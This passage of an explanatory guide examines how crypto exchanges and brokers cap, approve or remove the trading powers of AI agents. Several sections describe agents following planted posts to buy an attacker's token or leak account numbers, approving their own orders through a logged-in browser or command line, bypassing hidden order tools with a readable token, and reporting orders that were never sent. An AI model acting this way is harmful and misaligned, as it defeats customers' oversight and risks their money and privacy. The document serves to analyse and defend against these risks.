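She loses the whole stake, before fees. The exchange would probably liquidate the position a little earlier, but if the price jumps past that point, she can lose more than $500.

Four such orders fit within a $2,000 daily cap if the cap counts only the stakes. Together they create a $20,000 position, twice the value of her account. A 10% fall would cost her $2,000, and a 3% fall would cost $600.

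A cap that counts the full value of the position would instead allow a position of only $500, backed by a $50 stake, and a 10% fall would cost $50. Coinbase's limits cover futures, but its documentation does not specify whether the limits count the full value of the contracts or the money put up for them. A customer should find out before relying on the number. Before the agent places an order for US futures, Coinbase's tools can also show the price at which the exchange would close the position, so the program around the agent could refuse any order where that price is too close to the current market price.

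### What each cap measures

| Cap | Example | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | $500 per order | A single mistaken order for $5,000 | Twenty orders of $500 |
| Daily spending | $2,000 in 24 hours | The loop, after four orders | The same loop on the following days |
| Exposure | Positions worth no more than $2,000 | Purchases that build up over several days | Repeated buying and selling |
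| Loss | No more trading after a $300 loss | Further trades by an agent that keeps losing | Losses on positions it still holds |

An exposure cap limits the total value of an agent's holdings at any one time, including any bought with borrowed money. A cap based on the broker's records rather than the agent's would have stopped the TradeTrap agents that kept buying or selling because of false data about their holdings.

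A position limit also has to count unfilled orders. Knight's limits for some trading groups did not include them. Suppose an agent holds $1,500 of bitcoin under a $2,000 cap and places three limit orders to buy $500 each. If the check looks only at current holdings, each order appears to bring the total to $2,000 and passes. If all three fill, the agent holds $3,000.

An exposure cap does not limit how often an agent trades. An agent could buy $500 of a coin, sell it and buy it again all day without holding more than $500. If each round trip costs 1% in fees and price gaps, the agent loses $5 each time, or $500 over 100 round trips.

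A turnover cap, which limits the total value of purchases and sales, prevents this. *Weekly Trading Budget*, a help page from the exchange Crypto.com, describes one for agents that run on OpenClaw. The cap applies over a rolling seven days, and customers can set it between $1,000 and $20,000. Because sales count too, an agent that has spent its whole budget on purchases cannot sell if the price falls. The customer would have to sell the coins herself or raise the budget.

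Loss caps are closest to what most customers care about, but they are the hardest to enforce. Suppose code stops an agent and sells its holdings once it has lost $300. If the agent holds $2,000 of a coin, the sale should happen when the price has fallen 15%. But if the price has fallen 10% and then drops straight to 25% below where it started, the code can sell only at the lower price, and the loss is $500. A cap that counts losses only after a sale is weaker still, because an agent can avoid it by never selling its losing positions.

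Code can calculate the most an order could lose and, if that is too much, reject the order before it reaches the market. This works for options with a fixed maximum loss and for shares bought with cash, but not for short sales, whose losses have no upper limit. Such checks are still uncommon. Wang and Saxena found them in 4 of the 22 options-trading systems that can place orders, while 10 enforced some kind of pre-trade limit outside the model.

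### Preventing duplicate orders

A spending cap can miss a duplicate order because the duplicate is usually as small as the original. If an agent retries a $500 order because the reply to the first was lost, the customer may end up with $1,000 of the coin and still be within her daily cap.

Coinbase lets the agent's software attach an identifier to each order. According to Coinbase's guide for agents, a retry with the same identifier returns the existing order instead of creating a new one. The protection fails if the software generates a new identifier for the retry, because Coinbase then treats the retry as a new order. Before sending an order, the software should therefore save the identifier somewhere that survives a restart. Lobstar Wilde's restart shows why saving it only in the conversation is unsafe.

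The identifiers are not available for the international derivatives that Coinbase offers to some customers. For those, the guide tells the agent to look up its orders and completed trades after an uncertain result, and not to retry automatically.

Identifiers also do not stop a loop that treats every purchase as a new decision, because each order gets its own identifier. An exchange could instead compare the contents of orders and reject any purchase identical to one made in the past minute. In the $10,000 account, the loop could then buy only once a minute and would take about 20 minutes to spend everything. But the check would block a customer who wanted two identical orders, and an agent could get past it by accident if it ordered $500 and then $499.

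The most reliable check, which Knight lacked, compares each order with what remains of the customer's request. If the customer asked for $500 of bitcoin, the program records that amount, subtracts each completed or waiting purchase, and rejects any order larger than what is left. This works however many orders the agent sends and whatever identifiers they carry. But someone has to turn the customer's request into a number first, and if the model does this, it can get the number wrong.

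### A bad order within the budget

An agent can stay within every cap and still buy the wrong thing. Coinbase tested models with its tools and found that less capable ones may choose the wrong product, such as the ether-dollar market instead of the ether-USDC market. A $500 cap would not prevent this mistake, because it limits only the size of the order.

An attacker can also get around the caps by profiting from small losses across many customers. If he publishes a post telling agents to buy a token he already owns, and the agents of 1,000 customers obey, a $500 order cap still lets them spend $500,000 on it with one order each.

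A list of permitted assets that included only bitcoin and ether, for example, would prevent this. Coinbase's documentation describes no such list, and agents on Coinbase can trade more than 900 pairs of currencies and coins. The customer could put a filter between the agent and Coinbase to block orders for other assets, but it would work only if the agent could not bypass it.

Neither the caps nor such a list would catch a small, permitted trade based on faulty reasoning, like Claude's choice of oil options. To catch that mistake, someone who knows what the customer intended would have to read the order before the trade.

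## Robinhood's separate agent account and optional approval

The US broker Robinhood limits an AI agent mainly by giving it a separate account. The agent can lose everything the customer deposits there but cannot trade with her other money. She can also choose to read and approve each order before it is placed.

### From a beta test to an agent inside the app

Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May, in a beta test limited to shares. Customers could connect an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through Robinhood's MCP server. On the same day, Robinhood launched a credit card for agents, which had different controls.

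Connecting an outside agent takes some technical skill. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced a simpler product, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside the Robinhood app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user named the agent, chose one of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave it instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

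All user figures for these products come from Robinhood. PolicyLayer's *Robinhood let AI agents trade real money* quotes the earliest figure, from chief executive Vlad Tenev, and the comparison site Finder reports the latest.

| When | Customers with agent accounts | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2026 | Over 50,000 | Millions of dollars of trades a day |
| 29 September 2026 | Over 150,000 | Almost 30 million tool uses a day |
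| Finder's later figure | About 200,000 | More than $1.6 billion in trading volume |

Even the latest figure is less than 1% of the 27 million funded customers that Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reported in May. The volume, which counts both purchases and sales, averages $8,000 per account. The figures don't measure whether customers made money.

A tool use can be just a price check, although Roberts describes the 30 million daily tool uses as agents "transacting". Across 150,000 accounts, that total averages 200 a day each. An agent that looked up one price and its own holdings every four minutes would use tools about 195 times in a normal six-and-a-half-hour trading day, without placing an order.

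### What the agent can read and where it can trade

According to Robinhood, an outside agent can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts, including her account numbers, balances, positions, order history and watchlists, but it can place orders only in the agent account. For her other accounts, this has the same effect as tool removal. For example, the agent may find that she owns too many technology shares in those accounts, but she has to sell them herself.

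The agent also seems unable to add money to its own account. None of the tools that Robinhood listed in June were for transferring money, whereas Coinbase lets customers give an agent permission to make transfers.

A separate account can also prevent a mistake like the earlier one, in which an agent sold all 510 of a customer's shares instead of the 10 it had bought. If the customer keeps her other 500 shares in another account, the agent cannot sell them.

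Everything in the agent account remains at risk, including any profits. If $2,000 grows to $3,000, the agent can lose all $3,000 unless the customer withdraws the gain. Each new deposit also raises the amount the agent can lose.

The separate account does not protect the customer's privacy. If an agent that can also browse the web or send email follows a planted instruction to report her balances and account numbers, the attacker could phone her, pretend to work for Robinhood and quote her recent trades to sound convincing. This might do more damage than taking over the agent's trades, because he could try to persuade her to move money out of her main account.

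Robinhood warns that once customers share data with an outside AI provider, that provider's terms apply. Data shared with Robinhood's in-app agent may be subject to stricter limits. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the agent before its release describes a contract that barred Anthropic, the model's provider at the time, from training on their data. The agreement for customers may differ.

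PolicyLayer, which sells a tool for restricting agents, objects that Robinhood offered outside agents no read-only connection in the feature's first weeks. A customer who wants only analysis can get much the same result by leaving the agent account empty, since Finder lists no minimum deposit.

### Which orders an agent can place

Early information conflicted on whether agents could trade options. According to Robinhood's help page in June, agents could place only "long equities orders", meaning they could buy shares and sell those they held. But on 19 June, Tenev said customers with agent accounts were trading both equities and options. PolicyLayer quoted him, but in the same post treated options as something Robinhood had yet to enable.

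Finder's guide, which cites Robinhood's newer documentation, resolves most of this. Agents can now trade shares, options and crypto, but still not futures or event contracts. They also cannot place multi-leg options orders, which combine two or more options in a single order. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for the in-app agent, mentions multi-leg strategies only in a general warning about the risks of options.

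The ban on multi-leg orders rules out some complicated trades, but it also removes the guarantee that all parts of a trade fill together or not at all. If an agent builds the same position from two separate orders, one may fill without the other. The pair of oil options that Claude proposed to Inskip would carry this risk. Finder does not specify whether an agent may sell an option it doesn't already hold, a trade that can lose far more than buying one.

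The limit to long positions in shares is more clearly helpful. It should stop an agent from selling even one share the account doesn't own, and so prevent the runaway short selling that ruined one of the TradeTrap agents.

A customer should also check whether her agent account allows margin. Robinhood's launch announcement did not mention borrowing by agents, but the employee agreement allowed for agent accounts with margin and warned that testers could lose more than they put in.

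### Previews and approvals

Robinhood's June tools included one that previewed an order, simulating it and returning warnings, and another that placed it. PolicyLayer points out that the agent could place an order without previewing it, whereas tastytrade's server requires a preview of every order.

At the May launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate", which left much of the decision about when to do so to the agent. Robinhood warns that an agent can trade without a customer's confirmation if she has asked it to act without seeking approval.

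The in-app product has a setting called Trade Approvals, which makes the agent show the customer each order and wait for her to confirm it. Robinhood turns the setting on by default and shows it during setup, but she can switch it off at any time. It was unfinished when employees began testing the agent with their own money, and Robinhood told them not to rely on it.

Robinhood is still extending Trade Approvals to outside agents, and Finder reports that some customers do not have it yet. Those customers can instead use the confirmation setting in an AI application such as Claude Desktop, but the setting covers only orders sent through that application. A customer who connected another application would have to set up confirmation there too.

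A tester who switches approvals off may also not see the quotes and disclosures that Robinhood normally shows before a trade, according to the employee agreement. Someone placing her own order might notice from the quote that the price has jumped since she last looked.

### Whether the customer can set a cap

Roberts reports that users can limit how much the agent trades at a time, and Robinhood's September announcement refers to "limits you set". But the announcement doesn't describe a dollar cap per order or per day. The product page for the in-app agent lists a dedicated account, trade approvals and monitoring of outside agents. PolicyLayer also found no cap for outside agents and no list of permitted shares.

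The only firm limit on spending that Robinhood describes is the money in the agent account. The "limits you set" may be part of the strategy the customer writes for her agent. If so, they are instructions in a prompt, and the model can misapply them.

The credit card may have added to the confusion, because press coverage of the May launch described it together with the trading account. The card's owner can set a spending limit that the agent cannot change and can require approval of every purchase. A reader could easily assume that the card's limit covered trades too.

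A customer with an outside agent can add a cap by routing all the agent's orders through a filter. PolicyLayer's example allows trades of up to $500 in three named securities and sends anything larger to the customer for approval. The in-app agent connects to Robinhood directly, so its users probably cannot add such a filter.

Either customer can deposit money in instalments. If she adds $500 a week instead of $2,000 at once, an agent that cannot borrow can lose at most $500 in the first week.

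### Alerts, disconnection and Loops

Robinhood sends a notification whenever an agent trades, and the app shows a live record of the agent's activity. The customer has a kill switch that disconnects the agent with one tap, but the agent can keep trading until she uses it.

As with other kill switches, disconnecting the agent does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received, according to the employee agreement, so the user has to cancel any open orders separately.

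If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood offers to compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. It should be able to do this for its in-app agent, since it logged the whole conversation in its employee test. A customer with an outside agent types her instructions into another company's application, and Robinhood has not explained how it would see them, so she should keep her own copy.

Speed matters more when agents run on a schedule. Robinhood plans to add a feature called Loops that will repeat an instruction around the clock. Roberts described it as if it were ready, but Robinhood's announcement and product page list it as coming soon. The employee agreement describes what may be an early version, in which tasks can run as often as every minute and place several trades each time.

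Suppose a Loop runs every minute and buys $100 of a share whenever the share is down 2% on the day. If the share stays down and the agent buys on every run, it will spend $2,000 in 20 minutes. A customer who sees the first notification and disconnects the agent after five minutes will have bought about $500. If she is asleep, the agent will probably spend all the money in its account.

With approvals on, she would wake up to an order that still needed her approval, perhaps at a price that is hours old. That is much safer, but it defeats the purpose of a strategy meant to trade while she sleeps, so customers who want Loops to trade overnight will have a strong reason to turn approvals off.

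Tenev expects customers to compete over who can write the best strategy in English. In an interview quoted in The Daily Upside's *Good Vibes*, he said that if everyone just tells their agent to make money, "that's unlikely to be the best strategy". But an agent can misread a strategy written in English, and a Loop would repeat the mistake.

### $2,000 in the agent account and $50,000 elsewhere

Suppose a customer has $2,000 in her agent account, $50,000 in other Robinhood accounts, and approvals switched off. Her agent reads a false report that a small company is about to be taken over, and orders $2,000 of its shares. The account holds enough money and she has no cap, so the order goes through. She already owns the shares when she reads the notification, and the price then falls 60%.

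The table compares her loss with what could have happened under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Loss | Left across all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account, approvals off | $1,200 | $50,800 |
| Separate account, approvals on, and she refuses the order | $0 | $52,000 |
| No separate account, and the agent invests everything | $31,200 | $20,800 |
| Separate account, with another $2,000 borrowed on margin | $2,400 | $49,600 |
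| Separate account, but the agent buys options that expire worthless | $2,000 | $50,000 |

The separate account saves her up to $30,000 in this case. It works even if nobody notices that the report is false, and it would work equally well against a loop or a misread instruction. The approval step could save the remaining $1,200, but only if she is suspicious of the order, and she might have believed the report too.

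The margin example assumes that the price drops overnight, before Robinhood can sell the shares. She would lose the full $2,000 and owe another $400.

A false report could also reach the agent through the paid data services that Robinhood sells as Agent Apps. One tracks stories spreading on social media, where someone trying to push up a share price would plant a rumour. The employee agreement states that Robinhood approves outside add-ons but does not independently verify their content. If many customers use the same service and their agents run on the same few models, the agents may all buy at once. Roberts raises the possibility of agents moving into or out of an asset together, though nobody has yet reported this at Robinhood.

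These services also cost money whether or not the agent trades well. Most cost $10 a month ($120 a year) after a free trial, so an agent trading $2,000 has to earn 6% a year to cover the fee. The most expensive, an options service at $30 a month, would require 18%. Robinhood also charges for running the agent, although one OpenAI model is free until the end of 2026. A small balance protects the customer from a large loss, but it makes these fixed costs much harder to earn back than they would be on $50,000, where $120 is only 0.24%.

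## Interactive Brokers and Scalable Capital, where a person approves every order

Robinhood lets customers switch off order approval. When the US broker Interactive Brokers and the German bank Scalable Capital opened customers' accounts to outside AI agents in 2026, both required the customer to approve every trade. Interactive Brokers has since added a second mode without this requirement.

### From a draft to an order

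Interactive Brokers (2026) announced its connection to Claude on 1 June. *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* (Praissman, 2026) describes what happens when a customer asks for an order, such as a limit order to buy 100 shares at $50. The agent writes an instruction, which appears in a tab called AI Instructions on Interactive Brokers' trading platform. The customer can then discard the instruction, edit it in the order entry area or submit it. The agent cannot place the order itself, so nothing reaches the market until the customer submits it.

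She should check the trade in the tab, because the chat may not match it. One anonymous commenter under Praissman's article complained that Grok's option prices differed from those on the broker's screen, and that an option order Grok reported sending never reached the tab. The only harm from a missing instruction is a missed trade. But if the agent writes "10 shares" in the chat and 100 in the instruction, the tab is her only chance to catch the error.

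Scalable Capital launched its service on 25 August. The company said that users must approve trades and savings plans before they go through, and that AI assistants cannot make payments or withdrawals (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*). A savings plan deserves closer review than a single order because one approval of €200 a month commits the customer to €2,400 over a year.

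The claim that Scalable requires two-factor approval of each order is harder to confirm. Its product chief told Hong that the connection uses strong customer authentication, the European term for a check that requires two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. He did not say that the check applies to every order. Scalable Capital's *MCP & CLI for AI agents* promises order approval but doesn't explain where it takes place. FStech's *Scalable opens platform to AI agents via MCP* reports that agents can "buy and sell automatically". Both descriptions could be accurate if the agent prepares the order unprompted and the customer then confirms it. A customer could test whether approval is required by having the agent place a very small order.

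### A token the agent grants itself

tastytrade's server has a step that looks similar but involves no person: the single-use token that the agent gets by previewing an order. The token expires after 60 seconds, and the server ties it to a hash of the order, meaning a short code calculated from its details that changes if any detail changes. If the final order doesn't match the hash, the server rejects it, so an agent can't preview one share and buy a thousand.

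Suppose the customer asked for 10 shares and the agent misread this as 100. It previews an order for 100, receives a token for that order and buys 100 shares. Wang and Saxena write that the token confirms consistency between two calls of one agent. The server has therefore checked that the agent sent the same order twice, but nobody has checked that the customer wanted 100 shares.

A person can still approve orders if the AI application requests her approval before it uses the order tool. tastytrade labels its tools so that applications can identify which ones can place or cancel orders, but it lets customers decide whether to review each order or run the agent unattended. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* tells agents to get "explicit human approval" before they switch from the test system to real money, but the token check does not enforce this guidance.

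An agent might also approve its own orders at Interactive Brokers if it can operate a web browser that is already logged in to the account. It could open the AI Instructions tab and click the submit button. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* warns that customers who link browser-based agents give them "full control of your account". Scalable does not describe how approval works in its command-line program, which runs on the customer's computer. If the program accepts a typed "yes" as approval, an agent that can run commands could type it.

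| Connection | What releases the order | Can the agent release it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | The customer submits it on the broker's platform | Not through the connection, but perhaps through a logged-in browser |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | The agent submits it | Yes, within a separate pool of cash |
| Scalable Capital | The customer approves it, in a place Scalable does not specify | Not according to Scalable |
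| tastytrade | The agent presents a token from its own preview | Yes, unless the AI application asks first |

### What an approval screen needs

The customer has to approve each order through a channel the agent does not control, so a button in a browser the agent can operate is not enough. If the agent runs on the customer's computer, the customer could instead confirm a request in the broker's phone app with a fingerprint.

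The approval also has to apply to one exact order. tastytrade's hash would work well here if the broker gave the token to the customer instead of the agent. If she approved an order for 10 shares on her phone and the agent then changed the quantity, price or account, the token would no longer match.

The third requirement is the broker's own figure for the most the customer could lose, because the agent's figure may be wrong or manipulated. According to Interactive Brokers' *Getting Started with the Order Entry Panel*, the broker's ordinary order confirmation shows the trade, its amount, the commission and the expected effect on margin. Margin is the money a broker requires as security, and on an unprotected option it is usually much less than the possible loss. In the earlier example of the two put options, dropping the protective one raised the largest possible loss from $400 to $9,900.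 The customer would still see an order to sell the same put at $100, so she might miss the change unless the screen showed the $9,900 figure.

The broker has to calculate this figure for the whole account as it would stand after the trade. Suppose she owns 100 shares and has sold a call option, which obliges her to deliver 100 shares at $110 each if the buyer asks. If she sold her shares and the buyer then asked for them, she would have to buy 100 at the market price, which has no upper limit. Many brokers would block the sale, but a screen that assessed it alone would show no danger, because selling shares usually reduces risk.

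### If the price moves before she approves

An agent drafts an order to buy 20 shares at $100, and the customer opens the request 40 minutes later, when the price is $106. If it is a market order, she pays about:

20 × $106 = $2,120

That is $120 more than the agent planned to spend. If it is a limit order at $100, it fills only if the price falls back to $100, which may happen because the good news that prompted the purchase has turned out to be false.

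Waiting can cost more on a sale. If the agent proposes a market order to sell 100 shares when the price is $95, and she approves it after the price has fallen to $88, the delay costs her $700.

The broker could limit this by making approvals expire. For example, it could ask again if more than five minutes have passed, or if the price has moved by more than 1%, since the agent drafted the order. tastytrade's 60-second token has a similar effect when the AI application asks the customer before placing the order. If she takes two minutes to answer, the server rejects the order and the agent has to run a new preview.

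### What a person catches and what she misses

Approval works well against repeated orders. The faulty agent described earlier, which sent a $500 purchase every second, would fill her screen with requests but spend nothing until she approved one. She would also have a good chance of spotting a purchase of 100 shares instead of 10, or a sale of all 510 shares when she meant to sell only 10.

Duplicates are harder to spot when they arrive one at a time. If an agent retries an order after a lost reply, tastytrade does not remove the duplicate. The customer then sees a request identical to the one she just approved, and may assume her first approval failed. An approval screen should therefore show recent orders for the same security next to the new one.

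Planted text is a more serious problem. B2Broker, which makes trading software for brokers, offers a chat assistant that asks the customer to confirm each trade and a separate agent connection that does not. B2Broker's *Full-access safety* warns that without the confirmation, a successful prompt injection can move real money before the customer notices. A customer who is asked to confirm sees the order but not the post or article that led the agent to draft it. Wang and Saxena describe an attacker who needs only an order that is legal and looks ordinary, and they include agents whose orders a person approves among the possible victims.

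One of Wang and Saxena's examples would get past most approvers. Options cost more when traders expect large price swings, which is called high implied volatility, and they usually get cheaper once the awaited event has passed. Suppose hype about an upcoming announcement leads an agent to buy a 30-day call option, which gains value when the share price rises, at an implied volatility of 80%. If implied volatility falls to 25% after the announcement, the share price has to rise by more than 8.7% for the trade to make money. The customer sees an order to buy a call on a company she likes. The broker's figure for the largest loss would be correct, since a buyer can lose only the price of the option, but it would not show that she was overpaying. They point out that a person can't check a claim about implied volatility against a price chart.

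Nobody seems to have published data on how often retail customers catch an agent's bad orders. The nearest evidence in this field is the ReguSim study, in which a model reviewed the orders. The model, Claude Fable, wrongly approved more than twice as many rule-breaking orders when it also read the trader's explanation. People may react differently, but the result is a reason to show customers the order before the agent's argument for it.

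A June test by the investment firm Elm Wealth, which Hong reports, suggests that customers help more by questioning the size of an order than by arguing about where the market is going. Elm showed four models old front pages of the Wall Street Journal, but not what the markets did next, and had them make simulated trades. Over about 200 sessions, Claude beat human players 76% of the time, ChatGPT 63%, Grok 51% and Gemini 43%. But the models bet far too much. Their average positions in stocks were 7 to 12 times their capital, and the US market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. A 9% move against a position of 12 times capital would lose 108% of the capital. The people in the test competed with the models and did not review their trades, so it can't show whether approval helps.

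### Approving by habit

If an agent drafts five orders a day and one in a hundred is wrong, the customer approves good orders for about four weeks between errors. Each order that turns out fine gives her less reason to read the next one.

Approving orders one at a time can quickly become tedious. In a reader comment under Praissman's *Talk to Your Portfolio* (2026), a customer who had used Claude to set up a portfolio of 42 stocks asked for one button to review and submit all the trades, because he had to click on each one. At 30 seconds each, 42 orders would take 21 minutes. A single screen that showed all 42 orders, their total cost and the largest position might reveal an oversized purchase that would look normal on its own. The button would be dangerous only if the customer pressed it without reading the list.

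To qualify for Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading mode, which doesn't require approval of each order, a customer must first complete at least 10 trades of $100 or more over two weeks, approving each one. (*AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, on the broker's Irish site, lists no minimum size.) These trades show that she has used the system, but not that she can spot a bad order. Only completed trades count, so she can qualify by approving ten orders unread and gets no credit for rightly refusing one. Interactive Brokers plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative, which would better measure her ability to spot bad orders if it included a few.

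### The case for letting the agent trade alone

In August, PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* described Interactive Brokers as keeping AI "advisory-only", but in October the broker announced Autonomous Trading. It says the product gives customers greater scale, speed and discipline, and lets them act in markets that are open while they sleep.

The argument about speed is strong for a strategy that has to react within seconds, because an order may be worthless or harmful by the time a person approves it. But many of the broker's examples are not urgent. One sells options every Monday, and another trims any holding above 10% of the portfolio back to 8% each morning. A ten-minute wait would usually do little harm to either. A third closes any stock position that falls 15% below its purchase price, which an ordinary stop order can do with a single approval in advance.

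Discipline may be the better argument against requiring approval. A customer who has decided to sell after a 15% fall may break her own rule by refusing the order when it comes, because she hopes the price will recover. The person can also be more reckless than the agent. Jake Nesler, for example, kept overriding his cautious agent because he wanted bigger moves.

Interactive Brokers replaces the approval with limits on what the agent can do. The agent trades only in an AI Partition, a separate part of the account that the customer funds with cash. It cannot borrow, sell short or trade penny stocks, and the broker limits how fast it can submit orders. These limits apply even when nobody is watching. They also create a small risk, because orders in the partition last only for the day. A protective stop lapses at the close, and the agent has to place a new one the next morning. If its program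 has crashed overnight, the position has no protection.

Instead of approving every order, a customer could let the agent make small purchases of shares she has already listed, and have the broker or a filter send her only the orders that are large, involve a new company or could lose more than a set amount. If the agent placed five orders a day and one in ten met any of those conditions, she would get a request about every two days and have more time to read it. But an attacker who knew the threshold would keep his orders just below it, so the small purchases would still need a daily cap.

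## Charles Schwab and the removal of trading tools

An approval step still lets an agent prepare an order. Removing the trading tools is stricter, because the agent then cannot trade through that connection. The US broker Charles Schwab appeared to do this in October 2026, when it announced that it was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, but in November it began testing a connection through which agents can place trades. Schwab refuses agents that log in with the customer's password, and its October plans also barred agents from moving money.

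### What Schwab blocks and what it allows

Chief executive Rick Wurster told analysts on Schwab's third-quarter earnings call, "We are blocking unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients," according to Pan in The Epoch Times. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the firm's systems. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that such an agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. The firm therefore cannot confine the agent to a separate account or apply a lower spending limit to its orders.

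Wurster gave similar reasons in an interview with Bloomberg. According to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, he said that neither Schwab nor the client can control such an agent, and asked who would be liable if something went wrong. He said Schwab blocks major agents 10 to 20 times a week. The blocked agents include Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September to browse, fill in forms and make purchases for its user.

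That is a tiny number for a broker that handles 10.7 million trades a day, but it includes only the agents Schwab recognised. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when an agent is acting for a customer. This would help Schwab recognise agents that identify themselves, but a thief's agent would not. Agents may also use the telephone. International Business Times' *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* cites an Axios report that some had contacted bank call centres.

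Wurster's alternative was a set of MCP connections that would let an outside agent read balances and research but not move money. Schwab does allow orders, although International Business Times took the limit on moving money to mean that agents could not initiate transactions at all. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms* (2026), released on 12 November, describes a pilot for selected customers who use Claude. If their accounts are enabled for thinkorswim, Schwab's trading platform, they can "prepare, place, and manage trades" through Claude.

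Schwab adds that the client stays "in-the-loop" but does not define the phrase. It could mean she confirms each order on Schwab's own screen, or only that Claude asks for her approval before using the order tool. She can turn off that approval request in Claude Desktop. The announcement does not mention transfers, so the restriction Wurster described in October presumably still applies.

Letting an agent make trades but not transfers is a sensible safety measure. After a bad trade, the customer still owns whatever the agent bought, but after a transfer she may have nothing, as Lobstar Wilde's owner found. A thief who takes over an agent that can only trade has to profit indirectly, through the price of what the agent buys or sells.

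### JPMorgan's position

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank by assets, is stricter about outside agents. On 13 October chief executive Jamie Dimon told analysts that the bank would not admit "just any outside agent", because he considered that too dangerous for customers and the bank. He warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". A spokeswoman quoted in Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* said the bank bars third parties from logging in with customers' credentials "because it is not safe".

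An agent can still read some JPMorgan data through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. Plaid holds the customer's credentials, so the agent does not need them. But the agent cannot send money or pay bills. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that the bank has set no date for allowing agents to act directly.

ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026) notes that JPMorgan uses agents internally and that Dimon described the bank as "not against agents or for agents". He also said that customers who give an agent access should understand that they may be taking on the liability. JPMorgan's customer agreement will make this explicit from January 2027 by treating everything such an agent does as authorised by the customer.

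Citigroup and Bank of America took similar positions in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. Wells Fargo instead chose to allow agents at the customer's risk.

### How to take away an order tool

The simplest way to remove order tools is to leave them off the list that an MCP server gives the AI application. The model can still write "I have bought 100 shares", but it has no function to call, so no order goes out.

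The Indian broker Zerodha allows trading tools to be removed from its Kite MCP server. *kite mcp server*, the documentation for the published code, describes a setting called EXCLUDED_TOOLS. Whoever runs the server lists the tools to leave out, and the server does not register them when it starts. The documentation's example of a read-only server excludes place_order, modify_order and cancel_order.

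Zerodha also runs a hosted version, which customers reach if they follow its instructions for Claude Desktop. The company says this version excludes "potentially destructive trading operations" for security, a category that very likely covers those three tools. Because Zerodha controls the hosted server, a customer's agent cannot edit the setting.

The exclusion setting is empty by default, so anyone who runs the published code themselves has to choose which tools to exclude. A list of exclusions can also become out of date. If a later version added a tool for orders that wait until a share reaches a set price, a server that excluded only the original three tools would offer the new one to the agent. A list of permitted tools is safer because it leaves out new tools until somebody adds them.

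The access token, a digital key that software presents with each request, may still carry permission to trade after a tool is hidden. An agent that can read the token may therefore be able to bypass the server, as it might with tastytrade's, and send orders directly to the broker.

*Schwab MCP*, an unofficial server for Schwab accounts, uses the same key and secret whether trading is on or off. To turn trading on, the customer adds the details of a Discord or Signal account through which a person must approve orders. The credentials must therefore allow trading even when the server offers no order tools. An agent that can run commands on the same computer might use those credentials to trade without the order tools or a person's approval.

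The stronger method is to issue a token that has no trading permission. Schwab's older data connections broadly work this way. In 2020 Schwab announced that Intuit and two other financial technology companies would use tokens to download account information, without storing customers' passwords. Customers could choose which accounts to share with each company and change that access later. A thief who stole a data-only token could read the account, but the broker would reject any order sent with it.

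| What the agent has | If it calls a hidden order tool by name | If it contacts the broker directly |
|---|---|---|
| A tool list without order tools, on a server that still accepts the calls | The order may go through | It can trade if it can read a token with trading permission |
| A server that has not registered the tools, or rejects calls to them | The call fails | It can trade if it can read a token with trading permission |
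| A token limited to data | The broker rejects the order | The broker rejects the order |
| The customer's password | It does not need the tool | It can do whatever she can, unless the broker blocks it |

tastytrade's read-only setting belongs in the second row, because the server rejects calls to the hidden tools.

### What AI developers allow

The developer of an assistant can also withhold the ability to trade. When Robinhood opened to outside agents in May 2026, OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT features for analysing a user's financial data. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that these features could not carry out transactions or trade shares.

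This restriction covered only OpenAI's own finance features. A customer could connect ChatGPT to Robinhood's MCP server, which offered a tool for placing orders. Whether an assistant can trade therefore depends heavily on which connections its user adds.

Assistants that operate websites are harder to restrict by removing trading tools, because they can fill in an order form as a person would. National Law Review describes the agents that Schwab blocked, including Muse, as attempting to move clients' money, so Muse evidently does not refuse every such task. OpenAI released its own personal agent, Dots, a few weeks after Muse.

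Schwab's in-house assistant, Charley, is more limited. Charles Schwab's *Meet Charley, Schwab's New AI-Powered Assistant Designed to Help Clients Get Answers* (2026) lists the actions it could complete at launch, which include adding beneficiaries and updating contact details but not placing orders or transferring money. An assistant that cannot trade may therefore still be able to change the account. An attacker could use an outside agent with the same powers to redirect a customer's alerts before trying to take her money. A customer who wants a read-only connection should check for any tool that can change the account, including order tools.

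### What tool removal does not prevent

An agent without order tools cannot place a mistaken trade through that connection, whether the mistake would come from misreading an instruction, repeating a purchase or relying on a planted rumour. The customer does not have to choose a cap or read a stream of approval requests. But she loses useful actions as well as dangerous ones. If a share falls sharply while she is asleep, a read-only agent can only send her a message, because it cannot sell the share or cancel an old order to buy more.

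The agent can still leak what it reads, a risk that Robinhood's customers face too. Sharing only one account would reduce the damage.

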